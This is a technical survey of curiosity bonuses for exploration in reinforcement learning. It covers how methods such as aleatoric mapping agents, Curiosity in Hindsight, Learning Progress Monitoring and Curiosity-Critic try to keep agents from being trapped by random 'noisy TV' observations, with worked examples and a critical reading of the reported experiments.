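An agent that receives its bonus only after reaching an uncertain place has to find that place before it can learn to go there. *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes Plan2Explore, a 2020 method that avoids this delay. It uses the same variance bonus but searches for uncertain places with its world model before visiting them, which works because an ensemble can disagree about simulated futures. Looking ahead should save time, but it doesn't change the bonus, so disagreement caused by noise can still mislead the search.

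Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, bring disagreement closer to information gain. Their bonus adds up

log(1 + disagreement / noise variance)

over the quantities that describe the next state and the reward. If the agent's beliefs form a bell curve, this matches the information gain up to a constant factor. Dividing by the noise variance also removes the dependence on scale. After n observations, the disagreement about a coin is about 1/n of the noise variance, whether its outcomes are 0 and 1 or 0 and 10.

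This works only if the noise variance is right, and Sukhija and colleagues assume that it is the same everywhere. Suppose the designer sets it to 0.01, which is right for most of the maze, but a television's pixels have a variance of 0.25. After 100 frames, the disagreement about a pixel is 0.0025. The bonus is then log 1.25, or about 0.22, instead of log 1.01, or about 0.01. It will still shrink as the agent keeps watching, but at this point it is about 22 times as large as it should be.

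The method also adjusts the weight of the bonus automatically, so that the agent's current policy seeks at least as much information as a slowly updated copy of that policy. It performed best overall in simulated control tasks, including a humanoid that had to stand, walk and run. In some of these tasks the researchers added a penalty for large movements, which can lead an agent to do nothing, and the method still learned to move. The results are strong for exploration in general, but none of the main experiments includes a noisy television. Sukhija and colleagues list the computation needed to train the ensemble as a limitation.

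### When no hypothesis is right

The argument for information gain has so far assumed that the agent's hypotheses include the true process. If they do not, the model is misspecified, and the agent can keep overestimating or underestimating how much it will learn.

The estimate is too low if all the models make the same mistake. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, divide the average squared prediction error into three parts: the noise in the outcome, the bias that remains after averaging over possible training data, and the variance between models trained on different data. Disagreement estimates only the variance, so it disappears once five networks all fit the same straight line to a curve, even if the line fits poorly. A prediction-error bonus can instead be too high. Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development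 Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, warns that it can hold an agent wherever the predictor's computational limits keep its errors high.

The estimate can also be too high. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that heads comes up 25% or 75% of the time. At first it thinks they are equally likely. Each head triples the odds in favour of 75%, and each tail divides them by three, so the agent's beliefs depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. With a fair coin, this difference keeps returning to zero. Each time it does, the agent again thinks the hypotheses are equally likely and expects to gain 0.19 bits of information from the next flip.

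Choosing between two equally likely hypotheses should take only one bit in total. Yet the gains this agent expects add up to about 56 bits over 10,000 flips and about 560 over a million. The average gain per flip shrinks only as fast as 1/√n, like a count-based novelty bonus, and the agent's forecasts never become better than a guess. Rewarding actual rather than expected changes in belief, as Houthooft and colleagues do, would not help, because this agent keeps changing its mind.

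In other cases the bonus doesn't shrink at all. Suppose the average brightness of a noisy screen is fixed, but the agent believes that it drifts by about a tenth of the noise's standard deviation with every frame. Old frames then seem out of date, so the agent never becomes certain of the current average. The best estimate under this belief moves about 10% of the way toward each new frame's brightness, like the estimate of a network with a constant step size. The agent expects to gain about 0.08 bits from every frame forever. This would be correct if the average really drifted, because there would always be something new to learn, but here the agent keeps re-estimating a fixed number that it could have learned long ago.

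Neither agent can detect its mistake from its expected information gain, because it calculates that gain from the same faulty beliefs. It would have to check whether its predictions are actually improving, which a bonus for learning progress measures.

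## Estimating the noise and removing it from the bonus

An agent that knew the noise floor of every transition could subtract it from its prediction error and earn a bonus only for what it still had to learn. But the noise floor is unknown, so the agent has to estimate it from the same experience that trains its world model. Aleatoric mapping agents do this by predicting a variance as well as a mean. Curiosity in Hindsight gives the world model the random part of each outcome and measures how well the model accounts for the rest, without estimating the size of the noise.

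### Predicting the size of the error

The world model in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* is a neural network with two outputs. For each number in the next observation, one output predicts the mean and the other predicts the variance around it. Both depend on the current state and action, so the network can learn that pressing the remote control is noisy and walking down a corridor is not. For a single number, the bonus is

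bonus = (Y − m)² − η × v,

where Y is the actual value, m the predicted mean, v the predicted variance and η a weight that the designer chooses. For an image, the agent adds this up over the pixels.

The network never sees the true variance, so it has to learn v from its own errors. Training minimises

loss = (Y − m)² / v + λ × log v.

A large v makes errors cheaper in the first term but costs more in the second, and λ sets how much more. If e is the average squared error, the best v is the one where the slope of e/v + λ log v is zero, which gives

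v = e/λ.

With λ = 1, the predicted variance settles at the average squared error. For the fair coin from earlier, every toss has a squared error of 0.25, so the predicted variance is also 0.25, and with η = 1 the bonus is zero on every toss.

### When ignorance looks like noise

The average squared error e includes the model's own mistakes as well as the noise. The earlier model that still predicts 0.9 for the fair coin has an average squared error of 0.41, of which only 0.16 comes from the poor prediction, so the bonus should be 0.16. But if v has already settled at 0.41, the average bonus is zero, and the agent has no reason to keep tossing the coin and learn the right probability. The same can happen in a corridor where nothing is random.

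The bonus therefore depends on how quickly the network learns each of its two outputs. In a new place, the errors are larger than the predicted variance implies, so the agent earns a bonus. Training then improves the mean and raises the predicted variance. The method works as intended if the mean improves quickly, but if the variance rises to match the errors while the mean is still poor, the bonus disappears where the agent most needs it. The loss can prolong this problem, because the training signal for m is proportional to (Y − m)/v, so a high v makes the mean slower to learn.

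The researchers acknowledge that their method may not separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly, and that its variance estimates may be unreliable in places unlike the training data. This could make the bonus less reliable the further the agent explores. They found that some randomness in the agent's actions helped to offset misleading bonuses. In the grid world described below, they also clipped the bonus to between 0 and 1, so that an overestimated variance couldn't make it negative and drive the agent away from a new place. A bonus of zero still doesn't attract the agent there. They didn't need clipping in the video games, perhaps because their training method there limited how much the policy could change at once.

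Mavor-Parker and colleagues also considered adding a term to the loss that penalises large network weights, but it did not improve the results. They suggest that such a term might absorb some of the epistemic uncertainty. None of these choices enables the network to distinguish epistemic uncertainty from noise.

In one example, the researchers imagine a curious warehouse robot that gets distracted by another robot whose goal it does not understand. With enough observation, it might work out the goal and predict the other robot well. But if it learns to expect large errors before then, it will lose interest in something it could have learned.

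### A button in a grid world

The researchers first ran a version of the digit test described earlier, and the aleatoric mapping bonus became about equal for random and predictable transitions. They then placed agents in grid worlds with four or six rooms and counted how many different states each agent visited. One action, which otherwise did nothing, filled about half of the next observation with random values. Without this noise, agents with the aleatoric mapping bonus and agents with a prediction-error bonus explored about equally well, and both beat an agent with no bonus. With the noise, the prediction-error agent explored far less, while the aleatoric mapping agent was almost unaffected. A bonus based on disagreement between several models also resisted the noise, but random network distillation did not.

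How well the method works depends heavily on λ and η. Once v settles at e/λ, the agent subtracts η/λ times its average error, so this ratio should indicate how strongly the bonus is protected against noise. The table orders the researchers' tests of different settings by η/λ. It also includes the video game Super Mario, where the result is the furthest distance reached.

| World | λ | η | η/λ | Result without noise | Result with noise |
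|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 44 states | 3 states |
| Grid world | 1 | 1 | 1 | 85 | 5 |
| Grid world | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 100 | 70 |
| Grid world | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 92 |
| Grid world | 0.1 | 2 | 20 | 115 | 107 |
| Mario | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 1,092 distance | 451 distance |
| Mario | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 568 | 516 |
| Mario | 1 | 1 | 1 | 725 | 814 |
| Mario | 1 | 2 | 2 | 616 | 715 |
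| Mario | 0.1 | 2 | 20 | 598 | 641 |

In theory, a ratio of 1 removes exactly the right amount. This was enough in Mario, but in the grid world the agent found only 5 states with the noise, compared with 85 without it. The researchers attribute this to sparse grid-world observations, which make the network predict too little uncertainty. Clipping may also contribute. If the noise follows a bell curve and v is exactly right, the bonus for a single number averages zero before clipping. Raising the negative values to zero lifts the average to about 0.48 times the variance (ignoring the upper limit), so the agent again earns a bonus for noise. The effect is smaller when the agent combines many pixels, and inflating v removes most of it.

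An agent can still explore while subtracting ten or twenty times its average error, probably because v takes time to settle. Until it does, errors in a new place can be far larger than the network predicts.

The table gives mixed evidence on whether protecting against noise reduces useful curiosity. In Mario, the setting that subtracted least did best without noise and worst with it, while in the grid world the settings that subtracted most did best in both cases. The grid-world figures come from an early version of the code that recorded only one of 16 parallel copies of the agent.

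### Photographs in Mario and dynamite in Bank Heist

For Mario and Space Invaders, *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* gives agents an extra action that replaces the next frame with a random photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The agents trained on their bonus alone.

Without the photographs, aleatoric mapping agents did about as well as agents with a prediction-error bonus computed on the same pixels. Random network distillation and inverse-dynamics features did better than both. With the photographs, the aleatoric mapping agents beat all the alternatives, including disagreement between models. The researchers suspect that novelty and disagreement fail when the trap contains too many new states. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so even an exact count-based bonus of 1/√n would take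 about 5 million presses to fall to 0.1.

Replacing the photographs with random pixels gave a similar result in Mario, and disagreement did considerably worse than it had with the photographs. This is evidence against relying on a small ensemble when the noise has many forms, even though the ensemble worked well in the grid world. The aleatoric mapping agent's score eventually fell, but so did the scores of other curious agents in longer runs, probably because they had explored much of the game and had little reason to go back.

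Bank Heist can trap a curious agent even when researchers add no noise to the game. The player drives around mazes robbing banks and escaping the police, and can leave a maze through the side of the screen. The banks move to random places whenever the player enters or leaves, and the dynamite the player drops explodes at times that are hard to predict. An agent with inverse-dynamics features and a prediction-error bonus explored at first, then kept driving in and out of the maze and dropping dynamite.

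The researchers measured how many pixels the car covered in an average episode. Subtracting the predicted variance from the same inverse-dynamics bonus kept the agent out of the trap. This comparison is useful because the features stayed the same. The version that worked directly on pixels unexpectedly learned not to rob banks, so it avoided being chased and could explore for very long episodes. Two of its five runs explored well, two explored extremely well, and one stopped exploring. Coverage per episode favours agents that survive longer, so some of this success may have come from avoiding the police rather than from ignoring noise.

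### Less favourable results

Hou and colleagues later repeated the digit test and found that the aleatoric mapping agent's bonus took about 400 training steps to reach zero for both kinds of transition, compared with about 150 for their own method. During training, the bonus was temporarily higher for the random transitions because the variance estimate still lagged behind the errors, so an agent would have preferred the noise during that period.

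They also tested a car that has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. An extra control let the agent freeze the car and receive a random observation. The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and measured how many the agent visited:

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
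| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |

Of the seven methods tested, the aleatoric mapping agent explored the least without noise, and it lost 60% of its coverage when noise was available. The variance estimate may have removed useful curiosity, which would explain the poor result without noise, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. A poor choice of λ could also have hurt the agent's results, since Hou and colleagues were testing a competing method and the table of settings above shows how much λ matters. Still, a designer who doesn't know how noisy the environment is may have trouble choosing λ well.

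Other ways of estimating the noise floor face a similar problem. *Curiosity-Critic* trains a separate network to estimate the floor and notes that this estimate also includes errors the world model cannot reduce.

### Explaining an outcome after the fact

Jarrett and colleagues ask whether the agent can explain an outcome after seeing it, rather than whether it could have predicted it. A person who loses a bet on a die could not have predicted the roll, but they can explain the loss once they know what the die showed. If they still can't explain it, they have something to learn about the rules.

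Suppose an agent on a circular board can choose to roll a die and move forward that many squares. A world model that has learned the rule will predict the average move, 3.5 squares, and its squared error will average about 2.9 however long it trains. Curiosity in Hindsight adds a hidden variable z, which the agent works out from what happened. If the agent moves from square 10 to square 14, then z = 4. The model receives the old square, the action and z, and predicts the new square. Since 10 + 4 = 14, the error is zero, and rolling the die no longer earns a bonus.

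Now suppose that a spring on square 40 doubles every roll, and the agent has not learned this. Its model still adds z to the current square, but from square 40 the agent moves 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 squares. No ordinary roll explains a move of 12. The agent could explain a move of 4 as a roll of 4, but if it explained moves this way, z would be even every time it left square 40, while elsewhere z would be odd half the time.

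The method rules this out by requiring z to be independent of the state and action, so the values 1 to 6 must be equally common on every square. The best match under the old rule then pairs a z of 1 with a move of 2, a z of 2 with a move of 4, and so on, which leaves an average squared error of about 15.2. This error rewards the agent for returning to the spring until the model learns to double z on square 40, which brings the error to zero there too. A prediction-error bonus would still average about 11.7 on the spring, because doubling the roll quadruples its variance.

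Sometimes several values of z could explain the same outcome. For example, someone who bets on six and loses knows only that the die showed a number from one to five. The method can set z to one of these five numbers at random, which keeps all six values equally common whatever the bet. If z recorded only "won" or "lost", its probabilities would depend on the bet, so z would no longer be independent of the action.

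### Learning the hidden variable

Nobody tells the agent that there is a die or which numbers it can show. Jarrett and colleagues train three networks to find a suitable hidden variable:

1. A generator receives the state, the action and the actual outcome, and produces z.
2. A reconstructor receives the state, the action and z, and tries to reproduce the outcome.
3. A critic tries to match each z to the state and action it came from, among examples from other transitions.

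The generator and reconstructor learn to reduce the reconstruction error, and the generator also learns to make the critic fail. If z contains no information about the state or action, the critic can do no better than chance.

The bonus is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for any dependence the critic detects. The penalty matters for training the generator, but in practice it stays close to zero and has little effect on how the agent explores.

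Jarrett and colleagues prove that, if the reconstruction error has enough weight, the hindsight bonus is never smaller than the divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. This divergence is the part of average surprisal that learning can remove, so the bonus lasts as long as the model is wrong. In theory, the bonus also reaches zero once the networks have learned the true process, but this assumes that they can represent that process and that training finds it.

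### Results with and without noise

Jarrett and colleagues built their method on BYOL-Explore (2022), whose bonus is the error in predicting learned features of the next observation instead of its pixels. Their hindsight version keeps the same features.

They first tested both agents in a small maze where the agent had to get past four blocks and could see only a 5 by 5 area around itself. Without noise, both passed all four blocks. When the blocks moved randomly, BYOL-Explore rarely got beyond the first two, while the hindsight agent still explored the whole maze. Adding random pixels to a quarter of the frames slowed the hindsight agent slightly but did not reduce how much it eventually explored.

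The hardest test for the other methods added random pixels whenever the agent chose to do nothing. BYOL-Explore chose this action endlessly. Random network distillation, which had coped with the moving blocks, also explored much less. The hindsight agent did as well as it had without noise.

In Bank Heist, BYOL-Explore made little progress and the hindsight agent scored far higher, both with the game's natural randomness alone and with sticky actions added. The hindsight agent did well whether it trained on its bonus alone or also received the game's points. With only the natural randomness, the version trained on the bonus alone eventually outscored the one that also received points. Jarrett and colleagues suggest that reaching new cities requires the agent to survive and collect fuel, which also earns points, while an agent that seeks points directly may spend longer in each city. These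 scores can't be compared directly with the results for the aleatoric mapping agents, which were measured in pixels covered.

In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, BYOL-Explore explored almost nothing when it trained on its bonus alone and only a little more when it also trained on the game's points. The hindsight agent found most of the rooms in both cases. Without sticky actions, both methods explored about equally well, so adding the hidden variable did not seem to hurt exploration in a nearly deterministic game.

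Sticky actions reduced the number of rooms the hindsight agent found by only about 25%, but cut its average score by about 75%. Even with the noise removed from the bonus, the agent still dies when the game repeats an action at the wrong moment, so it spends more time in the early rooms.

The method also beat BYOL-Explore in most of ten difficult Atari games with sticky actions, but the researchers ran each game only once. The maze, Bank Heist and Montezuma's Revenge results come from three runs each. Those gains are large and appear with several kinds of noise, so they are fairly convincing despite the small number of runs.

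### When the hidden variable gives away too much

If nothing kept z independent of the state and action, the generator could copy the outcome into z. On the circular board, z would then be the number of the new square. The reconstructor could output that number without learning anything about dice or springs, so the error would fall to zero everywhere and the agent would have no reason to explore. Jarrett and colleagues call this disastrous for exploration.

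The critic should prevent z from giving the new square. If the agent visits all 60 squares equally often, such a z carries about 3.3 bits of information about the old square, while a z that gives only the roll carries none. But a critic can only penalise dependence that it detects, and even a small amount of undetected information can matter a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge, where the room number is enough to predict most of the picture.

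Jarrett and colleagues checked for leaks by training separate networks to predict the outcome in Montezuma's Revenge. With sticky actions, the error was highest when the network received only the hidden variable z, lower when it received the state and action, and lowest when it received all three. The hidden variable therefore seems to add information about the randomness without replacing the state and action. They still conclude that some information leaks. They also found that, without sticky actions, an agent trained on its bonus alone explored less under a setting that probably allowed more leakage.

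In another check, the researchers added a strip of random grey patches to the bottom of the screen, with probabilities that depended on the agent's action. A network given only z could reproduce neither the strip nor the rest of the picture. When it was also given the action, it reproduced the strip well but not the rest. A good hidden variable should behave this way, but they show only a representative example, not an average over many frames.

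The hidden variable can also carry too little information. If z recorded only whether the die showed a low number (1 to 3) or a high one (4 to 6), the average squared error would fall from 2.9 to about 0.67 and stay there, so the die would remain a noisy TV, though a weaker one. Making z larger avoids this but may slow learning, because it is harder to keep many numbers independent of the state and action. Jarrett and colleagues used a z of 256 numbers in every experiment and did not tune this size.

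Even a z of the right size can absorb something the agent could have learned. Jarrett and colleagues expect z to capture errors caused by an overly simple world model, which they count as an advantage because such errors could otherwise trap the agent. But z could also record whether the boiler door from earlier opened, and the agent would then earn no bonus for an error that a thermometer could have removed.

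## Bonuses for learning progress

Aleatoric mapping and Curiosity in Hindsight are both designed to identify which part of an error is due to chance. A bonus for learning progress doesn't require this distinction. It rewards the agent when its errors fall, however large they still are. If the error in a corridor goes from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 on successive visits, the agent receives bonuses of 1/2 and then 1/4. If the model already predicts a fair coin as well as possible, its squared error is 0.25 both before and after training on another toss, so the agent receives no bonus.

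Rewarding learning progress also helps with some misspecified models. The agent described earlier, which believed that a fair coin must land heads either 25% or 75% of the time, kept changing its mind and expected to learn from every toss. Its forecasts never improved, so its progress bonus would average zero.

Measuring progress is the hard part. The error on a noisy observation varies by chance, and one obvious way to measure how much it falls still rewards noise.

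### The 1991 system

Schmidhuber's 1991 system adds a second learner, the confidence module, which predicts how wrong the world model will be in a given situation. At each step:

1. The agent acts, usually choosing the action it values most and sometimes choosing at random.
2. The world model predicts the next observation, then trains on what actually appears.
3. The confidence module trains on the size of the world model's error.
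4. The bonus is the error that the confidence module predicted for this situation before step 3, minus the error it predicts for the same situation afterwards.

A standard reinforcement learning method then looks for actions that lead to the largest discounted sum of these changes.

Let c be the predicted error and e the actual one, and suppose each update moves c a share b of the way towards e. The bonus is then

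c − [(1 − b)c + be] = b(c − e).

Once c has settled at the average error, the positive and negative bonuses cancel out, even if the errors themselves are large. The bonuses from one situation add up to the first predicted error minus the last, because the predictions in between cancel. Before discounting, the total can therefore never exceed the error the module first predicted there.

The bonus depends heavily on that first prediction. If the module predicts an error of 0.2 in a new room and the actual error is 1, then with b = 0.1 the bonus is −0.08, so the agent is penalised for finding a place where it has much to learn. If the module instead starts by predicting large errors everywhere, the agent earns a bonus for entering new rooms even when the world model already predicts them well.

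Schmidhuber tested the system in a two-dimensional world with 100 states, some of which reacted to the agent predictably and others at random. He measured the world model's squared error on the predictable reactions only. This error fell up to 10 times faster than under random search, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where its model could still improve. The experiment shows that the idea can work, but the paper does not compare the system with an agent that has a prediction-error bonus, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from avoiding noise.

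The paper also describes a variant without a confidence module. A network learns to predict how each update will change the world model's output, and the bonus is the absolute value of that prediction. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for a fair coin and each toss moves its prediction up or down by 0.05. These changes average to zero, so the bonus disappears. If the agent instead took the absolute value of each change before averaging, every toss would earn 0.05. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber explains that noise produced wildly varying targets for the world model but changed it little in the long run, and the extra network was able to learn this.

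A progress bonus can also lead an agent to places it has never visited. Schmidhuber describes a world where every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains white noise. The agent only has to learn to open the next red box.

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) brought the idea to robotics with a robot that groups similar situations and tracks how its average error changes in each group. Averaging makes progress easier to detect, but it can take a lot of data. If the noise follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, the difference between two averages of 100 squared errors typically varies by about 0.2 by chance. Reducing this to 0.01 would take 40,000 observations per average. A robot that is learning slowly in a noisy place may therefore be unable to detect its own progress.

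### Do people follow their own progress?

Schmidhuber thinks people find learning progress rewarding. In his 2008 paper, he recalls learning to juggle three balls and noticing in the mirror that he grinned whenever he improved. He also proposes an experiment in which people learn to anticipate sequences of events and rate how rewarding they find it. If he is right, the ratings should be highest while their predictions are improving fastest, and fall to zero once the predictions are perfect or have stopped improving.

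Hou and colleagues took the idea for their method from *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021). They cite it for the finding that people monitor their own progress and tend to seek out whatever teaches them most.

People may well use both novelty and learning progress, relying more on one or the other depending on the task. Novelty explained people's choices best in the image-clicking experiment of Modirshanechi and colleagues, but that experiment did not include a model of learning progress, and its participants were looking for money.

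### Testing a model on what it has just learned

The simplest way to measure progress is to calculate the error on an observation, train on that observation, and calculate the error again. Suppose the model predicts m, the outcome is y, and the update closes a share a of the gap between them. The remaining gap is

y − new m = (1 − a)(y − m),

so the squared error after the update is (1 − a)² times what it was before. With a = 0.1, it falls by 19%.

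This calculation is the same whether or not y was predictable. Suppose the agent predicts 0.5 for a fair coin. After the toss, the update moves the prediction to 0.55 or 0.45, which lowers the squared error on that toss from 0.25 to 0.2025 and earns the agent a bonus of about 0.05. But the update makes the model slightly worse, because it raises the expected squared error on the next toss from 0.25 to 0.2525.

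If a is the same everywhere, this bonus is the prediction-error bonus multiplied by 0.19, so it ranks the coin and the corridors in the same order, and the agent still ends up in front of the television. As with disagreement between models, shrinking the step size as 1/n would make the bonus for noise fade, but it would also slow learning in new places.

The solution is to test the model on data that the update did not use, or on so much data that one observation hardly matters. *Driven by Compression Progress* uses the second approach. The bonus is the number of bits that an improvement in the model saves when storing everything the agent has ever observed. To compare the old and new models fairly, the agent has to run both over its whole history.

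A flexible model might still reduce its prediction error by memorising the history. Schmidhuber's 2010 overview therefore measures progress by the sum of the prediction error and the length of the model. Memorising a frame of 100 black and white pixels of static removes 100 bits of prediction error but adds about 100 bits to the model, so the agent earns no bonus.

This definition is sound, but each test takes more computation as the agent's history grows. Schmidhuber notes that practical systems have used only parts of the history. The two newest methods instead train a small network to estimate a baseline error, which the agent compares with its current error.

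### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues call their method Learning Progress Monitoring. It works as follows:

1. The world model predicts the next observation, and the agent records the logarithm of the mean squared error before training on that observation.
2. The recorded error goes into a queue of fixed length, together with the observation and action that led to it. The queue held 100 errors in the maze experiment.
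3. At regular intervals, the world model trains on the transitions the agent has stored. At the same time, an error model trains to predict the errors in the queue. Those errors date from before the update, so the error model learns how badly the previous version of the world model did.
4. The bonus is the error model's prediction minus the current world model's log error. It is zero until the queue is full.

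In short,

bonus = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model.

The agent scores every observation before training on it, which avoids the bias described in the last section. Once the world model has learned all it can about static, its current errors are the same on average as its previous ones, so the average bonus is zero.

Because of the logarithm, the bonus depends on the proportion by which the error falls. A fall from 4 to 2 earns 0.69, and so does a fall from 0.04 to 0.02. If each update cuts the error in a noise-free corridor by 20%, the bonus is about 0.22 every time, whether the error is 1 or one millionth. In theory, the bonus could keep the agent there until rounding errors or imperfect training stopped the improvement. This didn't happen in the digit experiment, where the bonus soon reached zero.

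Hou and colleagues considered keeping a copy of the previous world model and comparing its error with the current model's on each new observation. They rejected this as naive, but it has the advantage that most of the noise would cancel out, because both errors contain it. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the two models' predictions differ by 0.01, the difference between their squared errors typically varies by about 0.02, while a single squared error varies by about 1.4 around its average. An error model is smaller than a second world model, but it gives the agent a much noisier bonus.

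### What the proof shows

Hou and colleagues also prove a link between their bonus and information gain. They assume that the noise is independent from one observation to the next and follows a bell curve, and that the probability of the data depends on the model's parameters only through the mean squared error. For a data set of n observations, they then show that

bonus ≥ (2/n) × information gain,

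and that the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero (for the second half of this, different errors must also imply different probabilities). They conclude that the bonus rises and falls with information gain.

The inequality guarantees a large bonus when the agent learns a lot. Protecting the agent from a noisy TV would require the reverse, a guarantee that the bonus is small when the agent learns little. The reverse doesn't always hold. Suppose the agent gives 99% probability to a good set of parameters and 1% to a set so bad that the data are e¹⁰⁰⁰ times less probable under it. The agent gains only about 0.01 units of information by ruling out the bad set, because it hardly believed in it. But the bonus in the theorem averages the log error over the agent's initial beliefs, so even with a weight of 1%, the bad set makes the bonus about a thousand times larger than the lower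 limit.

The theorem also describes a slightly different bonus from the one in the algorithm. The theorem's bonus evaluates the new parameters on the same data that the agent used to choose them, while the algorithm's bonus uses new observations. Using new observations protects the algorithm better against noise, but the proof doesn't cover that version of the bonus.

A second theorem is meant to show that the agent needs the error model. If the agent compared the new parameters with a single older set instead of an average, the bonus could be negative even though the agent had learned something. The proof assumes that the older set fits the data better than the new one. But Hou and colleagues recommend choosing the new parameters that fit the data best, so no older set can fit better. Support for the method therefore comes mainly from its experiments.

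### Digits, mazes and games

In the digit test, the new bonus was similar for random and predictable transitions from the start. Episodic Novelty through Temporal Distance (EDT), a method that rewards observations that are far in time from remembered ones, kept giving random transitions a larger bonus.

The maze had three rooms and 2,176 states an agent could visit. Agents saw it as colour images and trained on their bonus alone. In one version, a wall of the middle room showed random pixels. In another, a random photograph replaced the agent's view when it stood idle. The Learning Progress Monitoring agent visited more states than any other agent in both versions, 1,434 with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs. Without noise, EDT visited the most states, 1,276, but the averages Hou and colleagues report imply that Learning Progress Monitoring visited nearly as many, about 1,269.

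The results for the car in the valley are less favorable to the new method. When the car had a control that produced random observations, the new method covered 67.0% of the 100 cells, against 61.0% for disagreement between models. Both figures come from five runs, and the new method's results varied a lot, so its lead is uncertain. Without noise, it covered 76.5%, and four of the other six methods, including disagreement, did better. Inverse-dynamics features reached 90.9% without noise but fell to 12.8% when noise was available.

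In the Atari games, the agents received the game's points as well as their bonus. Hou and colleagues added two idle actions, which replaced the screen with a random photograph in the noisy version. Their method came first in four of six comparisons. When they added the noise, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in UpNDown, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that had done best in Space Invaders without noise fell to a score of zero when they added it.

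The researchers also tried Montezuma's Revenge without added noise. The bonus shrank as the agent exhausted the part of the game it knew, then jumped after about 20 million steps when it entered a new region. The agent was earning points by then, while random network distillation needed about 50 million steps to do the same. This is some evidence that the bonus works in new rooms, where an error model with no experience might have predicted too small an error and made the bonus negative. It is little evidence of how far the agent would eventually get, because the random network distillation agents that scored thousands of points trained for far longer.

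Overall, noise hurts the method's performance less than its competitors', and the method gives up little performance in the maze in exchange for this robustness. Its weakest result is on the car task without noise. In a maze with deadly lava, another test without a television, it did about as well as a prediction-error bonus.

### Subtracting the error that will remain

*Curiosity-Critic* starts from the idea that each update should reward the agent for the total drop in the world model's error over all the transitions the agent has seen. The reward is therefore smaller if an update teaches the agent one thing but makes it forget another. Calculating this reward would require running the world model over the agent's whole history at every step.

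A rearrangement gets rid of most of the work. Take one observation whose error is 5 when the agent first sees it, then 4, then 2, and finally 1 when training ends. The falls are 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 4, the first error minus the last. The same cancellation happens for every observation, so without discounting, the sum of all the bonuses is the same as if each visit had earned

bonus = current error − error at the end of training.

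The agent can't know the final error in advance, so the paper replaces it with an estimate of the average error that will remain after unlimited training. If the model can learn the true averages, that error is the noise floor.

Several older bonuses follow from the same formula with cruder estimates of the final error. Assuming that the final error is zero gives the prediction-error bonus. Using the error after one update on the same observation gives the one-step fall analysed above. The paper calls this one-step version "Curiosity V2" and attributes it to Schmidhuber's 1991 paper. But his system rewarded changes in the confidence module's prediction, so the comparison below does not test his system.

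The formula rewards something a little different from progress. Suppose two transitions both start with an error of 1 and can be learned perfectly, but the error halves with each visit to the first and falls by 1% with each visit to the second. The total fall in error is 1 in both cases, but the bonuses add up to 2 for the first transition and 100 for the second, because the agent receives the whole remaining error on every visit. This encourages the agent to keep visiting transitions it learns slowly, which may help if the aim is an accurate model but can also keep it in one place for a long time.

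The method estimates the final error with a small network called the critic. After each update of the world model, the critic learns to predict the updated model's error on the observation the model just trained on. The bonus is the error before the update minus the critic's prediction, or zero if that difference is negative.

### Nine agents in a half-noisy grid

The paper tests this in the grid world mentioned earlier, in which half of the 900 cells show random pixels. Each cell in the other half shows a fixed pattern of 200 pixels, and neighbouring cells show shifted copies of one another's patterns, so the world model can generalise. The grid has no walls, and the agent has no task. It starts on the noisy side of the boundary, and 30% of its moves are random.

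The table shows the mean prediction error on the learnable cells after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs. An agent that had learned only to predict grey everywhere would score about 7.07.

| Source of bonus | Final error | Late training time spent in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| One-step fall in error | 2.94 | 32.2% |
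| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Random network distillation, given the image | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Random network distillation, given the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Critic, separate entry for each cell | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Critic, neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| True noise floor | 1.74 | 95.3% |

The prediction-error agent is a clear example of the noisy-TV problem. Random network distillation fails almost as badly when it receives the images, but not when it receives only the agent's position, which contains no noise. The neural critic gives the best result of any method that isn't given the true noise floor. It is also the fastest, reaching an error of 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for random network distillation with positions and 34,400 for the one-step fall.

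The layout favors random moves in this comparison. Nothing blocks the agent's way and the learnable half begins next to its starting cell, so even an aimless walk spends plenty of time there. According to the paper, random moves would do much worse in a maze.

The last column doesn't fully explain the errors. The paper says visit counts did badly because the agent kept dividing its time between learnable and noisy cells. But that agent spent more of its late training in the learnable half than the random agent did, and ended with more than twice the error. The agent whose critic had a separate entry for each cell spent only 32% of its time there and did very well. Something else must matter too, perhaps the order in which the agents visited the cells, since the world model trained on only one observation at a time and may have forgotten earlier ones.

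The paper leaves out disagreement between models because measuring it requires several world models. It also reports no results outside this grid, so it is still unknown whether the critic would work with camera images or on a long task.

### Does the critic inherit the bias?

The critic's training target is the error on an observation that the world model has just trained on, which is the same measurement that went wrong above. The paper argues that an update produces no expected improvement on pure noise. That is roughly right for a new observation, but not for the one used in the update. If the update closes a fraction a of the distance between prediction and outcome, the error, which is measured here by that distance, falls by the same fraction, even for static. A critic that learns this target perfectly will predict 1 − a times the current error, so static will keep earning a bonus of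 a times the current error. The critic averages out the chance variation in the one-step measurement but doesn't remove this bias.

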